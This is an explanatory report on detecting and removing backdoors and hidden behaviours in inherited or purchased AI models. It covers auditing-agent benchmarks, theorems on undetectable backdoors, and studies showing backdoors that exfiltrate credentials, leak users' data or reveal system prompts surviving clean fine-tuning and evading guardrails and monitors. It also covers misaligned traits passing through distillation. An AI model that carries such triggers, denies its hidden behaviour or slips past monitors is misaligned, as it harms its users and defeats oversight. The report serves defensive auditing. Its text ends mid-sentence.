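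In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them to deny these behaviours when questioned. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, an example of a *secret loyalty*. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

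The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could use ordinary chat plus one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an audit counted as successful if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by removing the usual chat formatting and having the audited model continue raw text from a wide variety of openings written by a second AI model. Two similar tools also helped. One let the agent write the start of the audited model's answer and reached 51.6 per cent, and the other made the audited model write the user's next message and reached 53.2 per cent.

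Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession. Sometimes they helped a great deal. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, though with the raw-text tool it succeeded in 15.

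Access to the weights may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the sparse autoencoder returned features related to the format of programming contests, which suggested a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have followed the clue. Anyone with the weights can also use the raw-text tool, whereas a hosted service may not offer the access it requires.

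How developers instil a behaviour affects an audit's success as much as the tool does, and a buyer does not know which method was used. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were relatively easy to audit. When models had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, audits succeeded on average only 22.2 per cent of the time across all tools.

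These rates also come from an easier task than a buyer faces. The agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and always made ten guesses, so it would have listed ten suspected behaviours for a clean model too. *AuditBench* measures how often auditors find a planted behaviour, but not how often they correctly conclude that a model has none. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to find than those that develop over a whole training run.

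### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Better tools may raise these rates, but testing has a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can test the model's accuracy on sample applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

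Their first theorem concerns a bank that can only query the model. The company adds a component that treats certain small details of the application as a digital signature on the rest, and changes the decision if the signature is valid. The component needs only the public key to check the signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the company's private key can feasibly find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Seeing some applications that trigger the change does not help anyone make new ones.

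This construction can be added to any model, so it is relevant to language models that customers can access only through a service. Its guarantee does not cover an auditor with the weights, who might notice the extra component.

The other main theorem covers auditors who have the weights, and even those who also have the training data. The company trains the model on the agreed data with the agreed method, but secretly chooses the method's starting numbers, which should be random. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also use to build encryption.

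Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, in which training adjusts only the last stage of the calculation, and networks with a single hidden layer. Modern language models have many layers, and training changes all of them, so the theorem does not show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in one. It does rule out any general claim that full access to a model and its data must be enough to find a backdoor. It also gives auditors of a training run another reason to insist on random numbers that the trainer did not choose.

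*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker using training data alone cannot teach a model a hidden rule for recognising triggers that is too complex for a defender to learn from examples. If the attacker teaches the model to distinguish triggers from other inputs with 250 labelled examples, a defender who has the weights and 250 labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and obtain a model that recognises the same triggers.

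Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with the theory. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When Kaneko based the rule on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The defender still has to get those examples, and there may be none before an attack. After an incident, the defender could get some from logs, work out the rule, and block new triggers as well as the ones already seen. Kaneko's theorem does not help the defender discover that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to someone who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, so it gives little reassurance about a volunteer who uploads a modified copy of a model.

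### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from a way of getting reliable answers from an unreliable program. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then for 27 + 23. The probability that all three answers are right, giving a total of 50, is about 0.61 (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common total makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would gain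 nothing, because the user almost never asks that question directly.

The method works because addition has a structure that lets the user rebuild one answer from several others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for prediction tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a rule such as a shallow decision tree. Their methods need only queries to the model. But nobody knows of a comparable structure for writing code or summarising a medical consultation. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real systems.

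Adding random noise to each input is simpler, but it works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who expects the noise can make the model give the same wrong answer for every input close to the targeted one, including the noisy versions.

### What a supplier's safety report is worth

Customers of closed models can run few of these tests themselves, so they depend heavily on what the supplier publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends about 60 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings. It argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is the category closest to a backdoor, and the report rates the expected harm from unknown cases of it as low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that such misalignment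 is harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

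METR's agreement is not a finding that the models are trustworthy. Limited abilities offer less reassurance with each new model, and a model that could not cause a catastrophe could still upload a firm's passwords. The report claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This is the claim most relevant to a planted backdoor, but the report spends less than a page on it.

The review was also light, because METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their published criticism is some evidence that they were free to disagree.

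Giving a reviewer more access does not always give the public more evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access to study a different question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing. Readers who trust METR learn something from that, but they cannot check its reasoning.

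The evidence a buyer can obtain therefore depends largely on what the supplier lets it, or a reviewer it trusts, examine.

| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | An upper limit on failures for the kinds of request tested; discovery of some hidden behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation | Rare triggers, including signature-based ones that no amount of querying can feasibly find |
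| Weights | Proof of a backdoor, if a scan finds a phrase that sets it off; more ways to search for hidden aims | Triggers defined by meaning, exact-match triggers and other kinds that scanners may miss |
| Weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base | Evidence of what the fine-tuning changed | Anything already in the base |
| Weights and training data | A search for poisoned examples; the strongest position for an audit of hidden aims | Poison that looks harmless, and backdoors planted through the weights or the random numbers used in training |
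| Weights and many known triggers, usually after an incident | Reconstruction of the trigger rule, if the attacker planted it through training data | Other backdoors, and any that the attacker wrote directly into the weights |
| A supplier's report with an outside review | The judgement of people who saw more than the buyer | Whether the unpublished evidence supports that judgement |

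## What fine-tuning removes from an inherited model and what it leaves

In experiments so far, fine-tuning on clean data has often weakened backdoors but seldom removed them, and it has left some almost unchanged. Fine-tuning could overwrite a backdoor that the developer cannot find, because it changes the model's weights and a backdoor exists only in those weights.

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a particular year. This backdoor remained after safety training, which included reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. But a downstream developer usually trains a model for a task such as fixing software, with different data and rewards. Later studies have tested whether that kind of training is any better at removing backdoors.

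### Three coding models before and after clean training

Zhan and colleagues, who built the coding model that uploads credentials when it reads a certain comment, did so to answer this question. They planted the backdoor in three models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, then trained each one as an unsuspecting developer might:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, they made 3,000 updates using 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing faults in software. None of this data was poisoned.
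2. In reinforcement learning, they ran 150 steps on a set of 1,600 further tasks. A program gave full marks for a working fix and partial marks for one that resembled the correct answer.

The tests measured attack success in 100 situations that contained the trigger, none of them from tasks used in the fine-tuning. An attack counted as successful only if the model issued the exact upload command. The tests also covered a backdoor that the attacker had strengthened with extra training before release to make it last, without seeing the developer's data.

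| Attack success | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, as released | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 22% | 76% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. Each percentage point represents one test out of 100. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a session, two rates rose noticeably during reinforcement learning, from 6 to 12 per cent for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model and from 34 to 42 per cent for the prepared backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers do not know why, or whether the rises would recur.

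Reinforcement learning ran for a twentieth as many steps, with a learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the weights) 100 times smaller, so it had less opportunity to alter the inherited model. These results therefore do not show that it is inherently worse at removing backdoors.

Longer training reduced attack success much more when the researchers used records the model had not seen. Another 3,100 updates on the same records reduced the rate in the 7-billion model from 20 to 17 per cent, and further training on them left it at 16 per cent. When the researchers switched to 4,871 unseen records, the rate fell to 2 per cent after a further 3,100 updates. The new records recorded failed attempts at fixing software, and this run was longer than the one it was compared with, so the novelty of the data may not fully explain the improvement. The researchers did not establish that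 the model was still good at its job afterwards.

The choice of data also affected the ordinary backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment, where some tasks appeared in both the attacker's and the developer's data, attack success after fine-tuning was 40 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion one. This version may be closer to normal practice, because developers often train on public datasets that an attacker can also download.

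A buyer might have noticed that something was wrong with the largest model from its score on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software faults. The clean version solved 33.7 per cent of tasks, the backdoored version solved 6.7 per cent, and the backdoored version solved 4.7 per cent after clean training. The test would not have exposed a problem in the smaller models, because their clean versions solved no tasks. Even for the largest model, a buyer would need the clean version's score for comparison, and a lower score would be weak evidence of a backdoor, since ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training data.

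### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain these results with a formula for the effect of a single clean update. The formula uses a *backdoor loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the malicious output after the trigger. The loss is low when that output is likely. For example, a probability of 61 per cent gives a loss of about 0.5.

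The formula also uses *gradients*. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. To improve the model on clean data, the training program moves the weights a small distance against the clean gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × G_clean

Here η is the learning rate. To estimate how this step affects the backdoor, multiply the change in each weight by the matching number in the backdoor gradient and add up the results. This gives

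new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients' values for each weight and adding the products. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, its backdoor gradient is (2, 0), the learning rate is 0.1 and the backdoor loss starts at 0.5.

| Clean gradient | Product of the gradients | New backdoor loss | Probability of the malicious output |
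|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0.5 | Stays at 61% |
| (−1, 5) | −2 | 0.7 | Falls to 50% |
| (1, 5) | 2 | 0.3 | Rises to 74% |

The top row shows how unrelated training can leave a backdoor untouched. The update improves the model's performance on clean data by making a large change to the second weight, but the backdoor depends only on the first. In a real model, the sum runs over billions of weights. It is close to zero if the backdoor and the clean task depend mostly on different weights, or if the effects on shared weights cancel out.

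Clean data contains no examples of the trigger followed by a normal response, so it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore the trigger, and any weakening of the trigger is a side effect. This side effect shrinks as the model fits the data, because the gradients get smaller and each update changes the model less. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the loss on clean data fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03 by the end of fine-tuning. A similar decline may explain why more training on the same records stopped helping the 7-billion-parameter model.

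The measurements broadly agreed with the formula, which predicts that clean training will weaken a backdoor when the product of the gradients is negative. The product was negative for all three ordinary backdoors and slightly positive for all three prepared ones. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among versions of one model with products close to zero, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23 per cent for the backdoors that were initially weakest to 95 per cent for the strongest.

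The formula describes only one small update, though, and the gradients change over thousands of them. It predicted that the first clean update would strengthen the prepared backdoors, but fine-tuning as a whole weakened them. Developers also cannot use the formula as a test, because calculating the backdoor gradient requires knowing the trigger and the malicious output.

### Backdoors that survived almost intact

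In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors were much more persistent in agents that leaked users' information. They fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data and tested them on τ-Bench, where agents use tools to serve customers, and WebArena, where agents browse websites. Even after thousands of clean examples, attack success stayed above 90 per cent on τ-Bench and at 100 per cent on WebArena. The clean data for WebArena came from the same dataset that the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed, so fine-tuning should have had a good chance of correcting the behaviour.

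Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. Three passes through 200 clean τ-Bench tasks raised a poisoned model's success at ordinary tasks from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, but attack success barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared during training, so the agent never lost reward for leaking data. It might not have lost any even with the trigger present, because the reward depended only on completing the task, and an agent can do that while leaking data.

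The researchers also tested several safeguards, including Watch the Weights, which compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's, finds the main directions of change, and flags tasks that produce unusual activity along those directions. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of ordinary τ-Bench tasks and all ordinary WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute the false alarms to a mismatch between the test tasks and the data used to define normal activity. A developer with better matched data might get fewer of them.

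Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four guardrail models, which read text and flag harmful content, could find examples that an attacker had slipped into a fine-tuning dataset. None caught more than 8 per cent. The one with the highest detection rate, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean τ-Bench examples, because customer service records legitimately contain addresses and card numbers. Another guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned examples in web data when they contained explicit instructions to the agent. It raised no false alarms, but the examples it missed would still have been enough to plant a backdoor.

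Even when the base model is sound, fine-tuning on data that only seems clean can add a backdoor. In the τ-Bench experiments, 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 produced an attack success rate of 97 per cent, while 40 had no effect.

Two guardrails that monitored poisoned agents as they ran did little to stop the attacks. With either in place, one poisoned model still leaked data in every τ-Bench task. On WebArena, attacks on another model succeeded 92 per cent of the time with no guardrail, 85 per cent with LlamaFirewall and 93 per cent with Granite Guardian. Boisvert and colleagues argue that these tools judge each input and output in isolation, whereas whether an action is harmful usually depends on its context, such as whether a customer's address is being sent to a delivery company or to a stranger's server.

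Some backdoors have triggers that neither a guardrail nor a person would detect in the text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length, regardless of its content. One of their backdoors, planted with code-writing data, made a model reveal its confidential system prompt. After they fine-tuned that model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic, it still revealed the prompt for about 40 per cent of triggered inputs. It sorted news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the usual accuracy check on a newly trained model would not have exposed the backdoor.

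Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the idea that clean data helps mainly when it contains the trigger. They mixed normal examples of the triggering length into the data used to plant the backdoor. When the trigger was one exact length, raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 reduced attack success from 97 to 78 per cent. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. The normal examples were present while the model learned the backdoor, so adding them afterwards could have a different effect.

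### Backdoors planted before the developer's training begins to matter

In most of these experiments, the attacker tampered with a finished model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead assumed an attacker who can only publish text online and wait for a developer to collect it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using clean fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

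With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0 per cent of requests after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning in the largest model. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the final figure was 10.5 per cent. These numbers look higher than they would in most other studies, because Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. A model with an 8 per cent chance of doing so on each try would score about 93 per cent:

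1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93

The measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many attempts, but it isn't directly comparable to the single-attempt rates that Zhan and colleagues report.

The attack rarely succeeded straight after the initial training and became more successful only when the developer fine-tuned the model. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which it would act as an agent. Once fine-tuning taught it the format, the backdoor began to work. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have found almost no sign of the backdoor, then activated it by training on entirely clean data.

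Attack success depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned text. Under the same conditions, one style had a success rate of 92.7 per cent and another 3.2 per cent. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and 92.7 per cent in the larger two. Commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment, and would be more vulnerable still if the trend continued to their size. Even 2,500 poisoned documents, about one token in 200,000, left a backdoor triggered by a rare string that worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, though this figure comes from a single training run.

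An attacker can also use further training to hide the damage that a backdoor does to a model's performance. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two coding models, then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks before release. In the smaller, 4-billion-weight model, planting the backdoor reduced the score on a test of command-line tasks from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6 per cent, so a developer comparing the backdoored model with the original on this test would have preferred the backdoored one. Over the same twelve steps, the attack's success rate went from 94.8 to 96.2 per cent.

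The repair was less complete in the model with 9 billion weights. Its attack success rate barely changed, from 84.1 to 83.8 per cent, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, fell from 54.3 per cent before the attack to 47.3 per cent after the repair. Much of the drop came from tasks where the model ran out of time. A buyer who recorded both timeouts and correct answers would have had a better chance of noticing.

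*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Three of the post's writers also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

### Why the results differ so much

After clean training, attack success ranged from zero for Zhan and colleagues' smallest model, when the trigger came at the start of a session, to 100 per cent for Boisvert and colleagues' web agents. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted successes. Zhan and colleagues gave the model one chance to issue one exact command, while Boisvert and colleagues counted any data leak during a multi-step task, which gave the attack more chances to succeed.

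The studies also differed in the amount and relevance of their clean training. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 updates of eight records each, so the model saw each of the 5,000 records about five times, and all the records concerned the task in which the attack took place. In the largest of Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench datasets, only 70 of 5,000 examples came from the airline tasks used in the test, and the rest were general examples of tool use. Low relevance cannot fully explain why the backdoor survived, because their WebArena data was highly relevant and had no effect on it either.

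How firmly the model learned the backdoor probably matters more. Boisvert and colleagues found that models learned a trigger made of meaningful text far more readily than one made of random characters. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 98.2 per cent for the meaningful trigger and 8.4 per cent for the random one. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning better. Their comparison of ordinary and prepared backdoors is the clearest evidence, because the developer's training was the same for both. The attacker's preparation alone raised the final attack success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20 to 76 per cent.

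A developer has no sound basis for choosing the encouraging figures over the discouraging ones, because the result depends heavily on what the attacker did before release, which the developer does not know.

None of these studies tested training on the scale of a major commercial product. Syros and colleagues ran at most 22 steps of reinforcement learning and Zhan and colleagues ran 150, on models with at most 30 billion weights. Cursor started from a far larger model and trained Composer 2 on a far larger scale. That much training might erase more of an inherited backdoor, or it might stop weakening the backdoor once the model had mastered its tasks, as happened in the smaller experiment.

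### Many exposures to a weak backdoor

Reducing attack success from 100 to 2 per cent sounds like a good defence, and it would be against an attacker with only one attempt. But a coding agent may read the same library, or files from the same source, many times a day. If each exposure to the trigger has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is

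1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. At the 20 per cent rate that remained in the 7-billion model, ten exposures would be enough for an 89 per cent chance.

The 2 per cent figure is realistic, since the same model issued the malicious command in two of 100 tests when the trigger appeared at the start of the session. But two successes are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures could be anywhere from about 21 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

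Exposures may not be independent either. Zhan and colleagues set the model to choose the most probable output every time, so repeating one of their tests should give the same result. An agent that repeatedly encountered the trigger in an identical context might fail every time or never. The calculation fits better when the contexts vary, as they would if the trigger were in a popular library that agents used for many tasks.

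The success rate per exposure would have to be below about one in 10,000 to keep the chance of any success in 100 exposures below 1 per cent. Showing that a model met this standard would take roughly 30,000 tests without a failure, all containing the right trigger. Blocking a harmful action is likely to be easier than training a model to that standard if a simple rule can recognise the action.

### What to measure before and after fine-tuning

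A developer who does not know the trigger for an inherited backdoor cannot measure its attack success rate, but can measure several related things. The developer should keep an unchanged copy of the base model to repeat the tests later.

Before fine-tuning, the developer can run the supplied model on a standard test and compare the results with those of the original release, if there is one. The developer should record timeouts as well as correct answers. A large unexplained drop in performance is a reason to reject the supplied model, but a normal score offers little reassurance, because many backdoored models have performed normally.

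If the developer has the weights, it can scan the model for triggers before and after fine-tuning. The second scan is necessary because a backdoor may start to work only once the model has learned to act as an agent. For any phrase the scanner finds, the developer can measure how often each version of the model responds to it. Even if a version never responds in 100 tests, its true response rate could still be 3 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

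The developer can test its own training process by planting a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the base model, such as one that makes the model print a fixed word after a made-up phrase. It then runs its normal fine-tuning on that copy and measures how often the phrase still triggers the word. This repeats Zhan and colleagues' experiment with the developer's own data and settings. If the test backdoor survives, the developer knows it cannot rely on its training to remove backdoors. If the backdoor disappears, the developer learns less, because a real attacker may have designed one to survive fine-tuning.

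A backdoor may become active only in the finished product. Syros and colleagues built one that worked only when the model ran in the coding tool Claude Code with a particular tool available. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time under those conditions and never when they removed the tool or used a different agent program. Session length can also matter. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues, a model leaked the conversation in 1 per cent of trials below 500 tokens and 75 per cent of trials at 700 tokens or more. The developer should therefore test with the agent program, tools and session lengths that its customers will use, and inspect the commands the agent runs as well as its final answers.

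If fine-tuning produces an adapter, the developer should test the model both with and without it. The adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so any backdoor it suppresses will return when someone removes or replaces the adapter.

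## Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's text, or from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to text. Developers use this to give a small, cheap model much of a large one's skill, but the student can also inherit the teacher's faults without copying any of its weights. Filtering the teacher's text may not prevent this. Experiments since 2025 have shown that a student trained on harmless text can still become harmful.

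### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, named it *subliminal learning*, and published their study in Nature in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment and repeat it with open models:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
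2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, a task that has nothing to do with animals.
3. The researchers discard any output that refers to the animal.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. Then they ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student develops the teacher's preference, although its training data contains only numbers. The same happens when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. But the preference mostly fails to transfer when the student starts from a different base model. This makes it unlikely that the training data contains an ordinary hidden message, because a different model could probably have learned from that too.

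The size of the effect varies widely between models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They measured how likely each student was to begin its answer with the teacher's preferred animal, averaged over training. Number sequences from a teacher with a preference raised this probability by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 0.03 points for sequences from a neutral teacher. The rise was 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, while the smallest model showed no rise.

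### Why harmless text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues used a theorem to explain why the teacher and student need a shared base. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. A fine-tuned teacher is the original model plus a small change to its weights, and that change slightly alters everything it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to reproduce those alterations through a similar change, which also gives it the teacher's trait. A student with different starting weights would need a different change, and there is no particular reason to expect that change to produce the trait.

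The theorem covers only a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the effect lasts through a full training run, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match only the spare outputs. It still recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

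At each step, the researchers took the dot product of the gradient for digit recognition and the gradient for the student's actual training. The same kind of product helps to predict whether clean training weakens a backdoor. Here it was positive in 78 per cent of steps, so most updates slightly improved digit recognition. The two gradients were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the small improvements added up. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

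In the owl experiment the teacher's preference comes from a system prompt, so the teacher and student start with identical weights and the theorem does not directly apply. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that does. A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer as it processes text. Adding a fixed list, called a *steering vector*, can shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards a love of cats. The researchers calculated the shift that the system prompt causes in the teacher:

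teacher's shift = average numbers with the cat prompt − average numbers with a neutral prompt

The researchers calculated the student's shift in the same way, by comparing its internal numbers before and after fine-tuning. The teacher's and student's shifts pointed in similar directions. Cancelling the student's shift removed over half of its new preference. When the researchers instead cancelled the teacher's shift while the teacher wrote the training numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

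This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Steering could not make the Qwen model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences from number sequences either. Different models use different internal numbers to represent the same animal, which would explain why traits usually do not transfer when the student and teacher have different base models.

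The two explanations are compatible, since one shows why imitation pulls a student towards a teacher with the same starting weights and the other identifies what the student learns. It is less clear how far the effect extends. In Blank and colleagues' language models, traits transferred only when the student trained an adapter, not when training could change all the weights. Training changed all the weights in Kitkana and Arora's student, which still acquired the teacher's ability, but that student was a tiny image-recognition network.

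### When the teacher only scores the student's text

If traits travelled only in text that the teacher wrote, a developer could avoid them by never training on such text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with misaligned teachers. They fine-tuned each teacher to respond harmfully in one kind of task, such as giving medical advice, and then trained students from the same original model in three ways. Some students imitated the teacher's text, and some matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The rest wrote their own text, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. For each of those tokens, the training program calculates a penalty:

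penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token. If the teacher instead gives it 0.4, the penalty is about −0.69, and training makes the student more likely to choose it.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers from students based on Llama-3.1-8B. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3 per cent of the time, and the original model 6.7 per cent.

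| How the student learned | Trained on varied everyday requests | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own text, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Scoring alone therefore transferred more misalignment than imitation did when the requests were varied. In a further test, the researchers filtered the student's text before training on it, deleting any samples that another model rated as misaligned. This removed 15 to 20 per cent of the samples but did not lower the final misalignment rate.

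Maths problems transferred much less misalignment, even though there were over six times as many of them. In another experiment, the researchers had a teacher misaligned in medical tutoring score text written by a model misaligned in summarising sports. The student's average misalignment rate was 51.7 per cent, compared with 52.8 per cent when the text came from the medical model. With the sports model as teacher, the rates were only 12.8 and 16.4 per cent. The teacher largely determined where the misalignment appeared, and the data affected how much the student acquired.

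These teachers misbehaved so often that a developer who tested them would probably reject them. The experiments show that filtering the data cannot make up for a bad teacher, but they don't show how much misbehavior a student would learn from a teacher that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers.

### Transfer between different models

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's offers less protection than the first experiments suggested. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) cite research by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects. Their own study used subsets of a real collection of ranked answers, which another team's method had selected for their hidden effect. These subsets made students flattering or misaligned, and the effect also appeared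 in students based on other models.

Reading the data more carefully may not expose poisoned examples. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge a full description of their attack and the behaviour it produced, but the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

### Detecting and suppressing an inherited trait

Hu, Koyejo and Potts found a way to detect some traits before training a student. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, the teacher's outputs should be most probable under that prompt. Their method keeps the original model's weights fixed and searches for a prompt that makes the suspicious data as probable as possible. It finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put that list into words. On number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while seven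 standard prompt-search methods never named it. The new method also recovered traits from data that had no effect on students in ordinary training, so a positive result does not prove that a student will change.

Egan and colleagues use several datasets from one teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and compare how the weights changed. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should produce much the same change every time, while a skill such as coding should matter more for some datasets than for others. For any direction of change, the researchers define

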